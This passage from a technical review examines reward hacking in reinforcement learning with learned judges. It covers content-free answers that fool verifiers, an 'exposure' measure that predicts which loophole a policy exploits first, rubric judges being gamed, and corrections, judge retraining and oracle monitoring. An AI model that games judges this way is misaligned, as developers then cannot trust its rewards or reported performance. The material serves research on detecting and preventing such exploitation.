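*Discriminative* judges, which give a verdict directly, did much better. The two xVerify models accepted at most 1.1% of the answers of any of the six kinds. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy using the 3-billion-parameter xVerify to check answers that the rule rejected. The reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 21.7% near the end of training and still rising, compared with a best of 15.3% using the rule alone.

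They give two possible explanations. The answer can mislead a judge while the judge writes out its reasoning, a step that a direct judge skips. Training on a plain choice between "correct" and "incorrect" may also teach a model to ignore superficial features of an answer.

These results are mildly encouraging for a classifier built on an embedding model, like DARLING's, because both explanations would apply to it. But xVerify is a small language model that outputs its verdict as text, and none of these experiments tested a classifier built on embeddings. The test answers also imitate tricks that worked on judges that reason, so an embedding classifier could resist all of them and still have weaknesses of its own. Content-free answers don't threaten DARLING in mathematics, because its correctness check there doesn't use a learned judge. The error that matters there is classifying two equivalent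 correct solutions as different, and none of these tests check for it.

### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

The tests on content-free answers left a puzzle. The untrained reasoning model accepted many of them, but Huang and colleagues' policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge then rewards it. They therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of rewarded examples to expect in each training step:

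$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times m$$

A pattern's exposure is *N* × *p* × *m*, where *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and *m* is the rate at which the judge accepts them. In one run with 256 responses per step, the starting policy produced one pattern in 2.13% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, giving an exposure of 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first.

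Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of content-free answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with whole-number answers. A learned judge alone determined the reward, and a rule-based checker graded the same responses only for measurement. They used seven judges, and the six whose accuracy they measured scored between 93% and 99% on a balanced set of the policy's own answers.

A policy of this size almost never gives content-free answers on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fitted any of the 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such responses per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught the policy the patterns before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers with about a quarter replaced by content-free ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these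 shares across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every share. This let them distinguish how often the policy produced a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps:

- 24 runs combined four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies.
- 9 runs tested the other three judges on hard problems.
- 3 runs used a policy without planted patterns, as a control.

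They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. In all 12 runs where this happened, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited.

| Measure taken before training | First exploited pattern ranked highest | AUC, 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
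| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Low accuracy of the judge | not applicable | 0.379 |

The AUC shows how well each measure separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones. Low accuracy has an AUC below 0.5 as a predictor of exploitation, so the more accurate judges were, if anything, exploited more. Four judges are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that high accuracy gives little assurance that a judge won't be exploited.

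In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the untrained one (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it from all three starting points and the untrained judge from only one. The fine-tuned judge was much more likely to accept the patterns that policies used to exploit the judges.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The first pattern to be exploited had collected between 234 and 804 rewards when exploitation began, and doubling a pattern's exposure about halved the time it took to reach that point. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established. But exposure describes only the start of training. In six runs out of the full set, a second pattern became established after the first, and each time the judge accepted the later pattern more readily.

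### The role of hard problems

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times in eight, policies did not exploit patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. In 12 pairs of runs, the two runs differed only in their problems. In seven of these pairs, exploitation occurred in the run on hard problems but not in the run on easy ones.

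GRPO's formula for the advantage explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group, each accepted response has an advantage of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses early in training, so an accepted content-free answer had an advantage of almost 2. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, so the advantage was only about 0.75. A policy gains less from a trick when it succeeds honestly more often. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which may account for part of the gap.

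Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Li and colleagues do in DARLING, would not remove this effect. Lyu and colleagues calculate that the advantage would still be about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

### What the planted patterns leave open

A quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs were content-free, so Lyu and colleagues ran a milder test. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3–3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors ranked them differently. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs, and exploitation began within the period they had predicted before training.

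However, the experiments start with a policy that has already been trained to produce the tricks. In the three control runs, the unaltered policy did not exploit the reward in 300 steps. Huang and colleagues' larger, 7-billion-parameter policy did start producing answers that exploit the reward without such training, after several hundred steps, but its exposure at the start might well have been too small to measure. The method also requires a list of candidate patterns, so it can't be used to anticipate a trick that nobody has thought of.

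For a diversity reward, the corresponding calculation would multiply how often the policy makes a particular superficial change by how often the judge then labels the two solutions as different. The first rate might be far from zero even without planting, because a policy that samples eight solutions varies their wording and layout. Both rates would be fairly easy to measure for DARLING's judge before training, and they would indicate the risk better than the judge's 89% accuracy does.

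### Weak and strong judges

In subjects such as medicine, a single reference answer is often too narrow, so some researchers give the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a good response should meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. They checked both judges against the majority verdict of a panel of three leading models from different companies. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of each.

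Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last evaluation and calculated what share all three panel models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise with the weak medical judge.

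Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of medical criteria. Among criteria newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly was much higher from the first evaluation onward. This suggests that errors are concentrated in the responses a policy is just learning to give, a pattern that a test on a fixed set of responses misses.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed that the policy itself had declined during training with the weak judge. Its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell by a quarter of its earlier gain. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

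Judges that compared whole responses without a rubric preferred the untrained model's responses to those of the model trained with the strong judge. Training had mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. A more accurate judge makes the reward follow the rubric more closely, but it can't correct a rubric that leaves out something important.

### Why 89% cannot be read off an accuracy scale

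In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to relate a judge's test accuracy to the results of training. Their test has 2,000 human-labelled responses, half of them correct. They trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with each of five tested judges as the reward, and tracked its accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, and those with 92% or more improved it.

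DARLING's 89% falls in the gap where Yan and colleagues trained no policy. The two sets of accuracy figures are also on different scales. Half of the responses in VerifyBench are correct, so a judge's Youden's *J* there is twice its accuracy minus 1. For DARLING's judge, the *J* that corresponds to 89% accuracy depends on the class balance, which is unknown.

| Judge | Accuracy | *J* |
|---|---|---|
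| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 |
| DARLING's judge, if its labels are evenly balanced | 89% | 0.78 |
| DARLING's judge, if 85% of its labels are "different" | 89% | 0.57 |

In the last row, DARLING's judge would rank below Qwen3-1.7B, whose rewards harmed the policy. With balanced labels, it would be much closer to Qwen3-4B. The 89% figure therefore doesn't establish which of the two models the judge more closely resembles, and the small sample of 200 pairs adds further uncertainty.

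The labels also come from different sources, as people labelled VerifyBench while the oracle, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labelled DARLING's pairs. The oracle scores only 83.3% on VerifyBench, but its accuracy at grading answers against a reference is weak evidence of how well it recognises methods.

The thresholds are uncertain. Math-Verify scores 67.0% on VerifyBench because half of the test consists of multiple-choice and free-text answers, which it handles badly. It scores 85.6% on numbers, and it worked well as the only reward when Huang and colleagues trained on mathematical problems. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, a judge with 75.8% agreement still brought some improvement in science, according to the panel. But Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited several judges with accuracies above 92%. The theory for random errors predicts that a judge with a *J* of 0.62 should slow learning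 without reversing it, so the harm from Qwen3-1.7B probably has another cause, such as exploitation, which Yan and colleagues did not test for.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know a judge's error rates, they can apply the correction described earlier for benchmark scores to individual rewards, subtracting the false match rate *m* and dividing by *J*. Suppose *m* is 0.1 and the false split rate is 0.2, so *J* is 0.7. An accepted response then gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is 1 for a correct response, which the judge accepts 80% of the time, and 0 for a wrong one. As with benchmark scores, the correction is less reliable when *J* is small. The published methods apply the correction after GRPO's standardisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

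Gupta and Joshi review the results. Cai, Wang and colleagues developed a correction that needs only the false split rate, which they estimate during training by sending about a tenth of the rule's rejections to a small judge. When they added false splits that depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers' natural errors, their corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models whose error rates they had measured on labelled examples.

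Both methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, and a correction failed even though it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against false matches that a policy can trigger. A correction with fixed rates would probably fail there, because the policy would raise the false match rate during training.

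### Retraining the judge on its failures

A more direct approach is to search for answers that fool the judge, label them as wrong and train the judge on them. According to Gupta and Joshi, *AdvJudge-Zero* did this with a judge that policies had exploited in 5 of 10 runs on MATH. Retraining cut the average number of false matches per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found answers that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The result covers only one combination of policy and judge.

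A policy can learn a new exploit after one is blocked. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs, each time with a rule that rejected one pattern. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, the policy exploited a different one, only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Retraining the judge on one round of failures may therefore delay exploitation only briefly, unless it also teaches the judge to reject related patterns or the developers repeat the search for failures as the policy changes.

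In DARLING, one could check for judge errors by looking for pairs of solutions from the trained policy that use the same method but that the judge classifies as different. Rewording solutions without changing their arguments would be an easy way to produce same-method pairs to test.

### Periodic checks by an oracle

Egashira and colleagues, whose checkers accepted any wrong answer containing a certain trigger word, also tried replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that when the perfect checker was used every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger word.

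Using an oracle at that rate would cancel out much of the compute saved by using a small judge. A DARLING training run makes 2.8 million comparisons, so checking every tenth step would require 280,000 judgments from the 70-billion-parameter oracle, and checking every second step would require 1.4 million.

### Measuring errors on the policy's own outputs

Using the oracle only to monitor training takes far fewer verdicts. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a judge's false match and false split rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, with an oracle's reward alongside the training reward. In one study they cite, the share of wrong responses rejected by a judge without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models being graded became stronger. That study compared different models and did not train a policy.

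Such monitoring worked for Huang and colleagues, whose regular checks with GPT-4o revealed the divergence in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and showed no comparable gap with xVerify. Developers can use monitoring to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep, but it doesn't repair the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap between the two closes as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when that score peaked. With the weak judges, the measure stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept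 rising almost to the end.

This measure depends on a written rubric, so it wouldn't transfer directly to a judge of whether two solutions share a method. For DARLING, fresh oracle labels on 200 pairs at each checkpoint would reveal a fall in accuracy from 89% to 75%, since the standard error of the difference would be about four points. Detecting a fall of three or four points would take several thousand pairs, which is still a tiny fraction of the comparisons in one training run. People should also label some of those pairs, to catch mistakes that the oracle and the judge share.
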